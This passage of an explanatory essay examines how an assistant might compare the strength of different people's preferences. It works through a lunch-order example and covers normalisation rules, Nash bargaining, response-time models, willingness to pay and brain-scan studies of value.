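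The lunch order shows how this works. Let $w_i$ be the true value of one point on each colleague's scale, and suppose we know only that every $w_i$ lies between a lower limit *L* and an upper limit *U*. Thai is better than pizza if

$$10(w_{\text{Dev}} + w_{\text{Eli}}) > 3(w_{\text{Ana}} + w_{\text{Ben}} + w_{\text{Caro}})$$

The worst case for Thai is that Dev's and Eli's points are worth *L* and everyone else's are worth *U*. Thai still wins if $20L > 9U$, which means that *U* is less than about 2.2 times *L*. So the assistant can choose Thai without knowing the unit, as long as nobody's point is worth more than 2.2 times anyone else's. The table shows how this limit changes with the score that Dev and Eli each give to Thai:

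| Score for Thai | Result if all points are equal | Largest ratio between points that leaves the result certain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pizza, 15 to 8 | 4.5 |
| 4 | Pizza, 15 to 14 | 1.1 |
| 5 | Thai, 16 to 15 | 1.1 |
| 10 | Thai, 26 to 15 | 2.2 |
| 20 | Thai, 46 to 15 | 4.4 |

A close result is certain only if we know almost exactly how one person's points convert into another's, but a lopsided result can hold even when the conversion rate is very uncertain. Someone who thinks one colleague's point might be worth ten times another's can't be certain about any row of this table. Thai would be certain to win only if Dev and Eli each scored it above 45. Thai beats salad at any conversion rate because everyone prefers it. As the range of possible rates widens, the assistant can rank fewer pairs, until it can rank only those on which nobody disagrees. Narrowing the range brings it closer to the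 complete ranking that adding up the scores would give.

Choosing the limits still requires the kind of judgement that Robbins thought no observation could prove, but it is an easier judgement to make. Someone who can't say whether Dev's gap is two or three times Ana's may still be confident that it isn't a thousandth of hers.

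## Can a fixed rule put everyone's preferences on one scale?

An assistant that can't judge how many of Ana's points equal one of Dev's could set the exchange rate by a rule. Normalisation means rescaling each person's utilities by a fixed rule so that the assistant can add them. The simplest version, range normalisation, puts each person's worst option at 0 and best option at 1:

$$\hat{u}_i(x) = \frac{u_i(x) - \text{worst}_i}{\text{best}_i - \text{worst}_i}$$

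For the lunch order, this divides Ana's, Ben's and Caro's scores by 5 and Dev's and Eli's by 10:

| | Pizza | Thai | Salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben and Caro, each | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Dev and Eli, each | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 3.2 | 0 |

Thai wins by 3.2 to 3. The margin would be the same whether Dev and Eli had originally scored Thai at 1 or at 1,000, so the assistant no longer needs the number it couldn't learn from their choices. Ana's 0.4 is the 40% that came from her choices among gambles.

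### An option that nobody would pick

Now suppose the salad bar closes. Thai becomes the worst option for Ana, Ben and Caro, so their scores for it drop to 0, and pizza wins by 3 to 2. Removing salad changes which of the other two meals wins, even though nobody would have ordered it. For Ana, the step from Thai to pizza grows from 60% of her range to all of it.

The result can also change while salad stays on the list. If Ana, Ben and Caro came to like salad slightly and scored it at 1 instead of 0, Thai would fall to 0.25 on each of their scales, and pizza would win 3 to 2.75. An assistant that draws up the list of restaurants could therefore change the result without changing how anyone feels about pizza or Thai.

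With only two options, each person has a single gap in preference strength between them, so a rule that makes everyone's gap equal gives the same result as a majority vote. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2020) shows that the group's choices under such rules can form a cycle when options are compared in pairs. Suppose ten colleagues choose between two meals at a time. Four rank salad above Thai above pizza, three rank pizza above salad above Thai, and three rank Thai above pizza above salad. Thai beats pizza by 7 to 3, salad beats Thai by 7 to 3, and pizza beats salad by 6 to 4.

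The remedy is to fix each person's scale once, across all the decisions they might face. Sen called this a broad approach, as opposed to a narrow one. If the assistant had set the scales before the salad bar closed and then kept them, Thai would still win by 3.2 to 3. With a broad scale, a person can also have more at stake on some days than on others. But setting the scale requires knowing where today's meals fall among everything a person might ever be offered. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept this requirement because they want only a standard for correct decisions, whereas an assistant also needs a practical procedure.

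### The axioms behind the 0-to-1 scale

Economists call summing range-normalised utilities "relative utilitarianism". In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) argue that a group's ranking of two options should depend on the other options too, because those provide the evidence of how strong a preference is. Arrow's third condition forbids using that evidence, so Dhillon and Mertens weaken the condition, chiefly by allowing the group's ranking to respond to intensity. They prove that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies the weakened set of conditions.

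Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simpler proof. They start from Harsanyi's weighted sum, which leaves the weights open, and add three conditions that fix them:

- **Separability.** The exchange rate between two people depends only on those two people's preferences. The group can't give Dev extra weight because his tastes are unusual.
- **Invariance.** Suppose everyone considers soup exactly as good as some gamble over the other meals. If people change their minds about which gamble, nobody's weight changes. Together with separability, this prevents the group from giving someone less weight for having bad taste.
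- **Anonymity.** The rule treats everyone alike, so all the weights are equal.

The exchange rate here is how much of Ana's chance of getting her best meal instead of her worst the group would give up to raise Dev's chance by one percentage point. Under relative utilitarianism, this rate is always one percentage point. Dhillon and Mertens reach the same rule using a weak monotonicity condition and a continuity condition in place of separability. Börgers and Choo's proof requires at least three people and more than six times as many options as people, so it would apply to the five colleagues only if they had more than 30 meals to choose from.

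Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, add one condition to Harsanyi's. If two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent, the group should be indifferent too. How plausible this is depends on what counts as equal strength. They measure strength in chances too, so Ana's preference for pizza over Thai comes to 60 percentage points and Dev's opposite preference to 100. They acknowledge that counting these points equally across people is an ethical choice, and that it treats everyone as equally capable of well-being even if they aren't.

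### Why not some other statistic?

Sen objected that a 0-to-1 scale is not uniquely fair, since other scales are just as symmetrical. For example, the assistant could put everyone's worst option at 0 and make each person's scores add up to 1. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli asked why nobody equalised the distance between the average option and the best one. The choice of scale affects the lunch decision. For each of six rules, the table shows how much Ana, Ben and Caro together would lose from Thai instead of pizza, and how much Dev and Eli would gain. The units differ from row to row, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

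| What the rule makes equal for everyone | Loss to Ana, Ben and Caro | Gain to Dev and Eli | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from worst to best | 1.80 | 2.00 | Thai |
| Sum of scores, with the worst at 0 | 1.29 | 2.00 | Thai |
| Distance from average to best | 3.38 | 3.00 | Pizza |
| Standard deviation | 4.38 | 4.24 | Pizza |
| Average distance from the median | 5.40 | 6.00 | Thai |
| Average gap between two options | 2.70 | 3.00 | Thai |

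MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord defend the fourth rule, variance normalisation, which divides each person's scores by their standard deviation. Ana's scores have a standard deviation of about 2.05 and Dev's about 4.71, so Ana's gap of 3 becomes 1.46 and Dev's gap of 10 becomes 2.12. The philosophers are mainly interested in someone who is unsure which moral theory is true, but the mathematics is the same for theories and people. They think a good rule should give each theory or person equal influence over decisions. They call this "equal say", though the relative sizes of a person's gaps still count, unlike in a vote.

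They reject range normalisation because it considers only the extremes. In their example, Sophie is 99% confident in a version of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% confident that lying is absolutely wrong. Range normalisation treats one lie as being as bad as that worst outcome, so Sophie must not lie to a murderer even to save her family. Similarly, a colleague who considered every meal either perfect or inedible would have full influence whenever the choice was between a perfect meal and an inedible one. A colleague who had ordinary tastes but loathed oysters would have little influence on any day when oysters weren't an option.

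MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord's first argument for variance starts with someone who gives every option the same score and so has no influence. The further someone's scores are from flat, the more influence they have. If distance has its usual geometric meaning, scores equally far from flat have equal standard deviations. But if distance is the sum of the differences, the argument supports the fifth rule in the table, and if it is the largest single difference, the argument supports range normalisation. So whether the colleagues get pizza or Thai depends on how distance is defined. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord concede that the usual definition isn't obviously right here.

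Their second argument uses the idea of voting power. Suppose one person gets slightly more weight, and nobody knows what everyone else will prefer. The chance that the extra weight switches the group from one option to another is proportional to that person's gap between the two. If equal influence means an equal chance of changing the decision, the last rule in the table follows. But people also care how much they gain when the decision changes, and that gain is the same gap. Multiplying the chance by the gain gives the gap squared, and the average squared gap is proportional to the variance. This argument is better than the first because it gives a reason for squaring the gaps.

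Variance normalisation still depends on how the assistant counts the options. If it adds a soup that everyone likes exactly as much as salad, the loss to Ana, Ben and Caro becomes 4.40 and the gain to Dev and Eli becomes 4.62, so Thai wins. Adding the soup doesn't change the result under range normalisation. To avoid such results, the assistant needs a reason for the weight it gives each option, such as how likely the group is to face it. People may disagree about those likelihoods, so the group would have to adopt one shared set.

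### Counting noticeable steps

Edgeworth proposed a unit in 1881 that doesn't depend on a menu. He wrote, "Just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable." Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, develop the idea using ordinary choices. Nobody can tell a coffee with one grain of sugar from a coffee with two, though anyone can taste a spoonful. They therefore assume that person *i* prefers *x* to *y* only if

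$$u_i(x) - u_i(y) > \delta_i$$

where $\delta_i$ is a just noticeable difference. Psychologists usually define this as the smallest change that a person detects 75% of the time. Dividing each person's utilities by $\delta_i$ expresses them in noticeable steps, and the group adds up the steps.

If all five colleagues notice improvements of one point, Dev and Eli gain a total of 20 steps from Thai and the others lose a total of 9, so Thai wins. If Dev and Eli notice only improvements of 4 points or more, they gain 5 steps and pizza wins. Finding their $\delta_i$ would take a long series of meals that differed slightly in quality, but closing the salad bar would not change the result.

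Argenziano and Gilboa derive the rule from a single condition they call Consistency. If a change affects only one person's goods, the group prefers it exactly when that person does, and is indifferent when that person can't tell the difference. So the smallest step that matters to Ana is also the smallest step that matters to the group, and the same is true of Dev. One of Ana's steps therefore has the same value as one of Dev's.

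The economist Yew-Kwang Ng had derived essentially the same rule in 1975. His main condition was that the group should prefer an option if at least half its members do and nobody has the opposite preference. Argenziano and Gilboa object that this condition would favor taking a cent from someone who won't notice and giving it to someone who will. Ng replies that their rule has the same implication. He also points out that Consistency assumes people care only about their own private goods. A shared lunch isn't private, since changing Dev's meal changes Ana's. Ng suggests holding other people's utilities fixed instead of their goods, but then choices alone don't provide all the necessary information.

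The rule has some attractive consequences. A disabled driver may notice every extra 100 metres from the car park when other drivers don't, so the rule gives that driver the nearest space. But if two people share a fine wine and a plain one, the rule gives the fine wine to the connoisseur, who perceives many steps between them. Argenziano and Gilboa admit that this seems unfair, especially if the connoisseur became discerning because they could afford good wine. They reply that over a longer period, the rule may favour giving the novice good wine, because the novice could learn to appreciate it and then perceive more steps. This reply doesn't help someone with a permanently dull palate, who would keep getting the plain wine however much they enjoyed the difference they could taste.

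How often people notice a difference is also an imperfect measure of its size. The psychologist Louis Thurstone showed in *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927) that differences noticed equally often are equal in size only if people's judgements of the items vary by the same amount. He thought it was safe to assume equal variation for near-identical weights, but that it was unlikely for pieces of English writing. Meals are probably more like the writing. A distracted colleague whose judgements varied from day to day would seem to perceive fewer steps, and would lose influence because of that inconsistency.

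### Multiplying gains over a fallback

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a way for people to reach an agreement without a common unit. It requires a fallback, which is what happens if they fail to agree. If $d_i$ is person *i*'s utility under the fallback, the group considers only options that leave nobody worse off than that, and chooses the one with the highest product of gains:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} \left(u_i(x) - d_i\right)$$

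Doubling all of Dev's scores doubles every product, so it doesn't change which is highest.

Suppose everyone gets salad if the colleagues can't agree. Multiplying each person's gain over salad gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 10 × 10, or 800, for Thai. Pizza gives 5 × 5 × 5 × 0 × 0, or 0, because Dev and Eli gain nothing. Thai would win even if a hundred more people joined Ana's side. If the group plans a whole week and multiplies each person's average daily gain, two days of pizza and three of Thai do better, at about 1,180.

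Nash proved that his rule is the only one to satisfy four conditions. Changes of unit or zero make no difference, the group never settles for an outcome when everyone could do better, people in identical positions get equal treatment, and removing an option that the group wouldn't have chosen changes nothing, provided the fallback stays the same. The last condition avoids the problem with salad, but the fallback now matters a great deal. The table shows how often the colleagues would have pizza if they could divide their days in any proportion:

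| What happens if they don't agree | Share of days with pizza |
|---|---|
| Everyone gets salad | 33% |
| Everyone buys their own lunch, worth 3 to Ana, Ben and Caro and 0 to Dev and Eli | 73% |
| Everyone gets pizza, as usual | 100% |
| Everyone gets Thai, as usual | 0% |

In the second row, Ana, Ben and Caro get more pizza because they can manage well without an agreement. AI alignment researchers who have discussed the method worry that it favours powerful people and rewards threats. Suppose two people are dividing $10, and one can destroy the other's $100 phone if they disagree. Nash's rule gives the entire $10 to the person making the threat, because keeping the phone counts as a large gain for its owner. A designer could exclude threats from the fallback, but would then have to decide what each person is entitled to.

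Without threats, Nash's method has an advantage over normalisation. If each dollar is worth the same to its owner, the sum of range-normalised utilities is the same for every division of the $10, even one that gives everything to one person, whereas Nash's product is highest at $5 each. Another bargaining rule, by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, gives everyone the same fraction of the largest gain they could get. With salad as the fallback, the result is pizza on 37.5% of days, and each colleague gets 62.5% of their largest possible gain.

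### Equal influence and real differences

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord distinguish three possible claims for a normalised scale: that it describes how people's preferences really compare, that it is fair even though the preferences really differ in strength, or that it offers reasonable terms when there is no fact about whose preference is stronger.

When a scale depends on which options are available, it is hard to believe that it measures how strongly people care. Closing the salad bar doesn't make Ana care more about pizza. A scale that runs from each person's worst possible life to their best avoids this problem, but its users would still have to believe that those two lives are equally far apart for everyone.

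Fairness is a better defence, and it is more convincing for people than for moral theories, since nobody can wrong a theory by ignoring it. In the earlier example of 100 hours of computing time, maximising total utility gave Dev 96 hours because he was ten times as keen as his colleagues. If 0 stands for getting none of the hours and 1 for getting all of them, range normalisation gives Dev and his four colleagues 20 hours each, however keen Dev is. That protects the others from a utility monster, but it would also give only 20 hours to a colleague who needed more for urgent medical research. Hausman considered this scale unfair.

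Someone who thinks there is no fact about whose preference is stronger can reply that the rule doesn't erase any real difference. Some AI alignment researchers argue on these grounds that a utility monster is a person to whom the chosen scale gives a lot of influence. On this view, people who dislike that result can choose another scale, but they should accept it if they have good reasons for the scale they chose. This reply is consistent, but it gives up the original reason for weighting by intensity, which was that Dev might really care more.

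Range normalisation can give a faint preference as much weight as a strong one. Suppose a sixth colleague, Fay, doesn't mind what she eats. Her scores are all equal, so she has no influence, and Thai wins by 3.2 to 3. If she then begins to like pizza very slightly more than the other two meals, the rule stretches that difference to a full point, and pizza wins by 4 to 3.2. An assistant that guessed Fay's scores from a few messages could produce the same change by mistake, because the less a person cares, the more the rule magnifies any error in estimating their scores.

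## Can intensity be inferred from what people do?

Range normalisation turned Fay's faint liking for pizza into a full point, so an assistant that uses it needs to know whether a preference is real. It could learn more by watching how reliably she picks pizza when she orders alone, how long she takes to decide, and what she gives up to get it. Economists and psychologists have studied such signals for decades, mostly to learn about one person at a time.

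### How consistently people choose

Someone who slightly prefers pizza to Thai food will often order Thai anyway, while someone who strongly prefers pizza rarely will. The Bradley-Terry model makes this precise. The chance that a person chooses *x* over *y* is

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b\,(u(x) - u(y))}}$$

where *b* measures how closely the person's choices follow their preferences. If *b* is 0, they choose at random. If it is very large, they almost always take the option they prefer.

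For one person with a steady *b*, the consistency of their choices provides the same information as gambles. Suppose Ana scores pizza at 5, Thai at 2 and salad at 0, and her *b* is 0.37. When she orders alone, she picks pizza over Thai on 75% of days and Thai over salad on 68%. The logarithms of those odds are 1.1 and 0.73, a ratio of about 3 to 2, which matches the gaps between her scores. The model also predicts that she will pick pizza over salad on 86% of days, which anyone can check against her orders. None of these choices involves risk, so her feelings about gambling don't distort the result.

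Comparing Ana with Dev is harder, because the formula contains only the product of *b* and the gap:

| | Gap between favourite and alternative | *b* | Product | Chance of choosing the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, a careful chooser | 3 | 0.37 | 1.1 | 75% |
| Dev, a careless chooser | 10 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 75% |

Dev cares more than three times as much as Ana, but he orders while reading his email and often taps the wrong meal. An assistant that saw only their orders could not tell them apart. If it assumed that everyone had Ana's *b*, it would estimate Dev's gap as 3 too and choose pizza for the colleagues.

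Consistency is also a poor way to tell strong preferences apart. If *b* is 1, someone with a gap of 5 chooses something other than their favourite about once in 150 lunches, and someone with a gap of 10 does so about once in 22,000. An office is unlikely to order enough lunches to detect the difference.

People may also choose an option consistently because it is easy to see that they prefer it, even if they don't care much about the difference. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare two improvements to a chatbot's answer, correcting an obvious spelling mistake and removing dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the improved answer in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model would assign both improvements about the same value, even though the second matters more.

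The formula also assumes a particular pattern of random variation. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, point out that without some such assumption, the frequency of choices reveals nothing about preferences, not even their direction. In their example, someone can take 1 for certain or a 1-in-20 chance of 20, and their appetite for risk varies from day to day. This person takes the sure amount 60% of the time, yet the gamble has the higher utility on average because they strongly prefer it on the other days. Ben could likewise order pizza on three days out of five and still like Thai more on average, if he barely prefers pizza on those three days and craves Thai on the other two.

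People are often inconsistent when they compare chatbot answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. If all the comparisons were equally difficult, people picked their usual favourite about 80% of the time. Participants were especially inconsistent when they had first called an answer only "slightly better", so the researchers left those judgements out when they tested models. This fits the idea that weak preferences produce unstable choices.

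But answers can also be unstable because the annotator has no preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' answers range from stable preferences, through weak ones that depend on context, to responses that reflect no preference. An annotator with no view still has to choose an answer. If they always choose the one on the left, they may look consistent until someone swaps the two answers.

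### How long people take to choose

People usually take longest to choose between options they like about equally. Psychologists explain this with the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence for each option builds up, with random fluctuations, until one option is far enough ahead. The smaller the gap in utility, the longer this takes and the more likely people are to choose the option they like less.

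Let *g* be the gap and *a* the lead that a person requires before deciding, which measures their caution. In the simplest version of the model,

$$P(\text{favourite}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2ag}} \qquad \text{average time} = \frac{a}{g}\tanh(ag)$$

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows, and when the gap is zero the average time is $a^2$. The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with *b* equal to 2*a*, so the second adds something that choices lack. Here are its predictions for someone whose caution is 1:

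| Gap | Chance of choosing the favourite | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 0.10 |

People's choices look almost the same whether the gap in value between two options is 3 or 10, but people take three times as long to choose when the gap is 3. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) shows mathematically that response times help most when preferences are strong, which is when choices are least informative.

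Decision times also appear to solve the problem of Ana and Dev. We can infer the product of caution and the gap from their choices. If we count each choice of the favourite as 1 and each choice of the alternative as −1, the average choice divided by the average decision time equals the gap divided by caution. Multiplying these two quantities cancels caution and leaves the gap squared. If Ana and Dev both pick their favourite 75% of the time, Dev should decide about 11 times as fast.

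However, this calculation assumes that the random fluctuations are the same size in everyone. If Dev's gap, his caution and his fluctuations were all ten times larger, his choices and times would be the same. So response times, like gambles, can't fix the unit, and the calculation gets one only by assuming equal fluctuations. Someone could defend that assumption by arguing that people with similar brains have similar fluctuations, but the timings don't support it.

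In *Revealed strength of preference*, Konovalov and Krajbich (2019) tested whether real response times are informative enough to be useful. They analysed experiments on gambling, waiting for money, and sharing money with a stranger, each with 30 to 61 participants. In every experiment, people were slowest when their other choices implied they were nearly indifferent.

In one experiment, all 61 participants first decided whether to accept a coin toss that would win them $12 or lose them $7.50. Forty-four refused, and those who refused faster generally showed a stronger dislike of losses across their 30 choices in the full experiment. The rank correlation was 0.43. It was similar, at 0.41, among the 17 who accepted, though with so few people that result could be chance. This is impressive for a single decision, but ranking people by their speed would still put many pairs in the wrong order.

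Slow choices were also less stable. When participants in the gambling experiment faced the same problem twice, the choices they later reversed had taken 2.36 seconds, against 1.4 seconds for those they repeated. Konovalov and Krajbich could also estimate people's attitudes from the slowest tenth of their decisions, without looking at what they chose. These estimates correlated with estimates from the choices themselves at 0.44 to 0.71. The researchers used slow decisions because people can be quick at any strength of preference but are rarely very slow unless they are close to indifferent. So if Dev hesitates between pizza and Thai, he probably doesn't care much which he gets, but if he answers at once, he may care a lot or a little.

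These results compare people, but they don't show who cares more about the outcome, which is the comparison a lunch vote requires. Konovalov and Krajbich imagine Anne and Bob, who both choose $40 in two weeks over $25 today. Anne takes 5 seconds and Bob takes 10, so Anne is probably more patient. But if neither sum matters to her, she might still care less than Bob about the outcome. Her speed suggests how far she is from indifference, relative to the noise in her own decisions.

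Response time may also reflect things other than intensity. Konovalov and Krajbich note that Anne might be younger or use a rule of thumb, and that complexity, the size of the stakes and practice all affect response times. Most of the decisions they studied took one to three seconds. In a longer decision, a pause might mean careful thought about something important rather than indifference.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove a result that needs far weaker assumptions than the drift-diffusion model. They assume only that a larger gap at the moment of choice produces a faster choice. Suppose Ben orders alone for 100 days and has pizza on 60 of them. Now pick any time limit, and count only the choices he made within it. If pizza is at least level with Thai at every possible limit, Ben likes pizza at least as much on average. Formally, if *p* is the share of pizza choices, and $F$ gives the share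 of each meal's choices that he made within time *t*, the condition is

$$p\,F_{\text{pizza}}(t) \ge (1-p)\,F_{\text{Thai}}(t) \quad \text{for all } t$$

This rules out the earlier possibility that Ben barely prefers pizza on most days and craves Thai on the rest, because the cravings would produce a cluster of very fast Thai orders.

That theorem gives only the direction of a preference. A second theorem shows which of two preferences is stronger, provided the random variation is symmetric. It uses a cutoff time for the fastest choices instead of the average time. If Ben chooses pizza over salad 80% of the time, the cutoff is the time within which he makes the fastest quarter of those pizza choices (0.2 divided by 0.8). If he chooses pizza over Thai 60% of the time, the cutoff is for the fastest two-thirds (0.4 divided by 0.6). If the first cutoff is 1 second and the second is 3 seconds,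 his preference for pizza over salad is stronger than his preference for pizza over Thai, so he must prefer Thai to salad, even if nobody has ever offered him that choice.

Neither theorem requires us to know exactly how a gap turns into a time. But the second assumes the conversion is the same for every choice, which is plausible for one person's lunch choices and much less so for two people's, since Ana may read menus more slowly than Dev.

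### Response times in AI training

Researchers have recently started adding response times to the data that AI systems learn from. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) used data from an existing experiment, in which people chose between amounts of money at different dates, in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*. They fitted a separate model to 100 choices from each person and predicted another 40. The average error rate was 6%, and the models that used response times predicted better than those that used choices alone. This is good evidence that response times help predict a person's choices from that person's own data.

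Two other studies relied on simulated people. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* fitted the drift-diffusion model to participants in three real datasets, then used the fitted models to simulate answers to a learning system's questions. The system found the best option more often when it used response times as well as choices. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, used pictures from a real collection but generated the preferences with an existing scoring model and the choices and times with the drift-diffusion model. Their method beat learning from choices alone. Both results show that the methods work if people decide as the model assumes. Sawarni and colleagues also assume that one reward function describes all users, so their method can't show that one user cares more than another.

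In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tested a method that uses annotators' response times. Because annotators work at different speeds, the method compares times only within one annotator's work, and it uses the order of the times rather than their length. With simulated times, it needed 61 to 83% of the data to match ordinary training. In comparisons of chatbot answers by 227 crowdworkers, the real response times were not a useful signal.

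Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that this was because the crowdworkers also had to rate the strength of each preference, fill in categories and justify their answers, all of which added to the recorded time. A simpler task might work better, but reading two long answers still takes far longer than glancing at two snacks, and much of that time has nothing to do with preference. When the researchers instead used a cleaner signal, ranking comparisons by how many of four annotators agreed, accuracy on a separate benchmark rose by 3 points. But agreement doesn't measure intensity, since four people can all slightly prefer the same answer.

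### What people will pay, or wait for

What Dev will give up for Thai food is a more direct test of how much he wants it. Suppose he would pay up to £1.25 to have Thai instead of pizza, but only up to 25p to have noodles instead of rice. If these sums are small enough that each pound matters equally to him, the first preference is five times as strong as the second.

Between people, the price also depends on how much a pound matters to each of them. If $g_i$ is a person's gap and $\lambda_i$ is the utility they lose by giving up a pound, the most they will pay is

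$$m_i = \frac{g_i}{\lambda_i}$$

A rich person usually has a small $\lambda_i$, so they can offer a lot for something they only slightly prefer. Suppose Ana, Ben and Caro are well paid and a pound is worth 2 points to each of them, while Dev and Eli are short of money and a pound is worth 8 points to each. With the original gap of 3 points, Ana, Ben and Caro would each pay £1.50 for pizza, or £4.50 in total. With the original gap of 10 points, Dev and Eli would each pay £1.25 for Thai, or £2.50 in total. An assistant that chose the higher total offer would order pizza, even though the preferences for Thai add up to 20 points and those for pizza to 9.

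One remedy is to rescale the offers. Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators to put a price on better chatbot answers, then divided each annotator's prices by their standard deviation. This is the variance normalisation described in the previous section. It stops rich annotators from dominating, but it also removes any real difference in how much annotators care. An assistant could instead estimate $\lambda_i$ from people's incomes, but it would need to know those incomes and assume that people with equal incomes value a pound equally.

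Waiting seems fairer than paying, because everyone has the same number of hours in a day. In one special case it is exactly right. Suppose Ana, Ben and Caro earn £60 an hour, Dev and Eli earn £15, and all of them can work as many hours as they like. An hour of waiting costs Ana £60, at 2 points each, and costs Dev £15, at 8 points each. That is 120 points for both, so the time they will wait is proportional to their gaps:

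| | Gap | Would pay | Would wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben and Caro, each | 3 | £1.50 | 1.5 minutes |
| Dev and Eli, each | 10 | £1.25 | 5 minutes |

Thai wins the waiting contest by 10 minutes to 4.5, but only because a pound matters more to Dev in exact proportion to how much lower his wage is. Measuring intensity by waiting instead of payment replaces a bias towards people with spare money with one towards people with spare time. If Dev has to collect a child from nursery at one o'clock, he can't wait 5 minutes however much he wants Thai food, while a colleague with an empty afternoon can wait an hour for something they barely care about.

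Effort has a similar problem. An assistant could ask each colleague to write a paragraph in support of their choice and measure intensity by its length. That would favour fast typists and native speakers, and disadvantage anyone who finds writing tiring. Waiting and effort are also wasteful. When Dev pays £1.25, someone else can spend it, but nobody benefits from the 5 minutes he spends in a queue.

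Requiring a small effort is still useful for detecting very weak preferences. If walking is easy for Fay but she won't go to the next room to vote for pizza, the assistant has some reason not to give her a full point.

### What brain scans add

Brain scans might seem to avoid these problems by measuring how much people value something directly. In *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value* (2009), Krajbich, Camerer, Ledyard and their colleagues at Caltech used scans to help groups decide whether to pay for a public good, meaning something everyone can use whether or not they contributed. People have a reason to understate how much they value a public good, because they can then enjoy it while others pay. Ideally, a group would pay for the good only when it was worth more than it cost, and would charge nobody more than it was worth to them. Economists had proved that no rule can guarantee this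 when the organisers don't know how much each person values the good.

The Caltech team scanned participants' brains and used a pattern-recognition program to predict their values. Medical Xpress (2009) describes the information in the scans as "noisy" and imprecise, but the payment rule compensated by taxing people on both the value they reported and the value predicted from their scan.

A rough prediction is enough, as a simplified version shows. Suppose a scan is right 60% of the time about whether someone values a park highly, and the organisers charge £10 whenever it disagrees with the person's report. An honest person expects to pay £4 and a liar expects to pay £6, so lying is worthwhile only if it saves more than £2. With a £50 charge, it would have to save more than £10. The organisers can also give everyone a refund equal to the honest person's expected charge, so that honesty costs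 nothing on average. If the scan were right 90% of the time, a £10 charge would deter anyone who stood to save less than £8 by lying.

In this scheme, the scan only has to agree with honest reports more often than with false ones, because the precise values come from the reports. Krajbich later showed in his thesis that any informative signal of value could be used instead of the scan. In principle that includes response times, though people can slow down on purpose, and Konovalov and Krajbich warn that customers might do so to hide how much they want something.

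The scheme addresses whether people report their values honestly, but it does not settle how one person's value compares with another's. A pattern-recognition program learns from cases in which the researchers already have a value for each person, so its predictions use the same scale as those values. If the scale is money, differences in wealth affect the predictions. If someone claimed that equal brain activity meant equal satisfaction, Robbins could reply, as he did about blood tests, that this would test brain activity rather than satisfaction.

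Scans may not work equally well for every kind of value, either. Khaw, Grab and colleagues (2015), in *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation*, asked people how much they would pay for environmental proposals. Their answers did not correlate with activity in the brain areas that usually track how much people value goods. In some participants, the answers were instead related to activity in an area associated with cognitive control. Perhaps the participants had no settled value for the proposals and worked out an answer on the spot, or perhaps people value nature in a way that those areas don't reflect. The scans alone don't show which explanation is right. This matters because shared decisions are often more like an environmental proposal than a choice of snack.

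One of the Caltech researchers, Antonio Rangel, imagined scanning a random sample of the people who would benefit from a new highway instead of holding a vote. That is at least conceivable for a highway, according to Caltech's announcement of the study, but it would be impractical for a small decision such as what five people should order for lunch.

### Repeated requests, edits and abandoned tasks

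An assistant can see some behaviour without any special equipment. It knows who asked twice, who rewrote its draft and who left the conversation. Each of these may indicate a strong preference, but each also has ordinary explanations:

| What the assistant sees | How it might reflect a strong preference | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Dev asks for Thai three times | He wants it badly | The assistant ignored him, or he repeats himself about everything |
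| Ana rewrites the whole order | She cares about the details | She types fast, or her manager will check it |
| Eli leaves the chat | He is unhappy with the result | He is satisfied, busy, or has given up |

Asking again and editing both take a little effort. If Ana corrects a draft, the improvement was probably worth more to her than the effort of making it, but the edit doesn't show how much more. If she leaves a mistake alone, fixing it probably wasn't worth the effort to her, or she didn't notice it. The same effort also matters more to some people than to others, as a pound or an hour does. Leaving a conversation is harder to interpret because it doesn't even show whether the person was satisfied. They may have got what they wanted or given up on getting it.

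Inferring preferences from behaviour fails when habit, tiredness, context or strategy also affects the behaviour, which *Aggregation* calls the inversion problem. In one of its examples, a smart pantry keeps buying crisps because its owner eats them whenever they are there, though the owner would rather eat something healthier. In another, doctors prescribe differently late in the day because they are tired, and a training method that learned from those prescriptions would copy the effects of tiredness as if they were medical judgement. Frequent use of a product is also an unreliable sign that people are satisfied with it.

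One partial answer is to compare each person only with themselves, as Kaufmann and colleagues did with response times. If Dev usually accepts whatever the group orders and today sends three messages about Thai food, today's lunch probably matters more to him than most. Three messages from Eli, who always sends that many, are weak evidence. This method corrects for chattiness and typing speed. It can help the assistant decide when to let Dev have his way, as long as the assistant doesn't assume that one person's unusual day reflects as strong a preference as another's.

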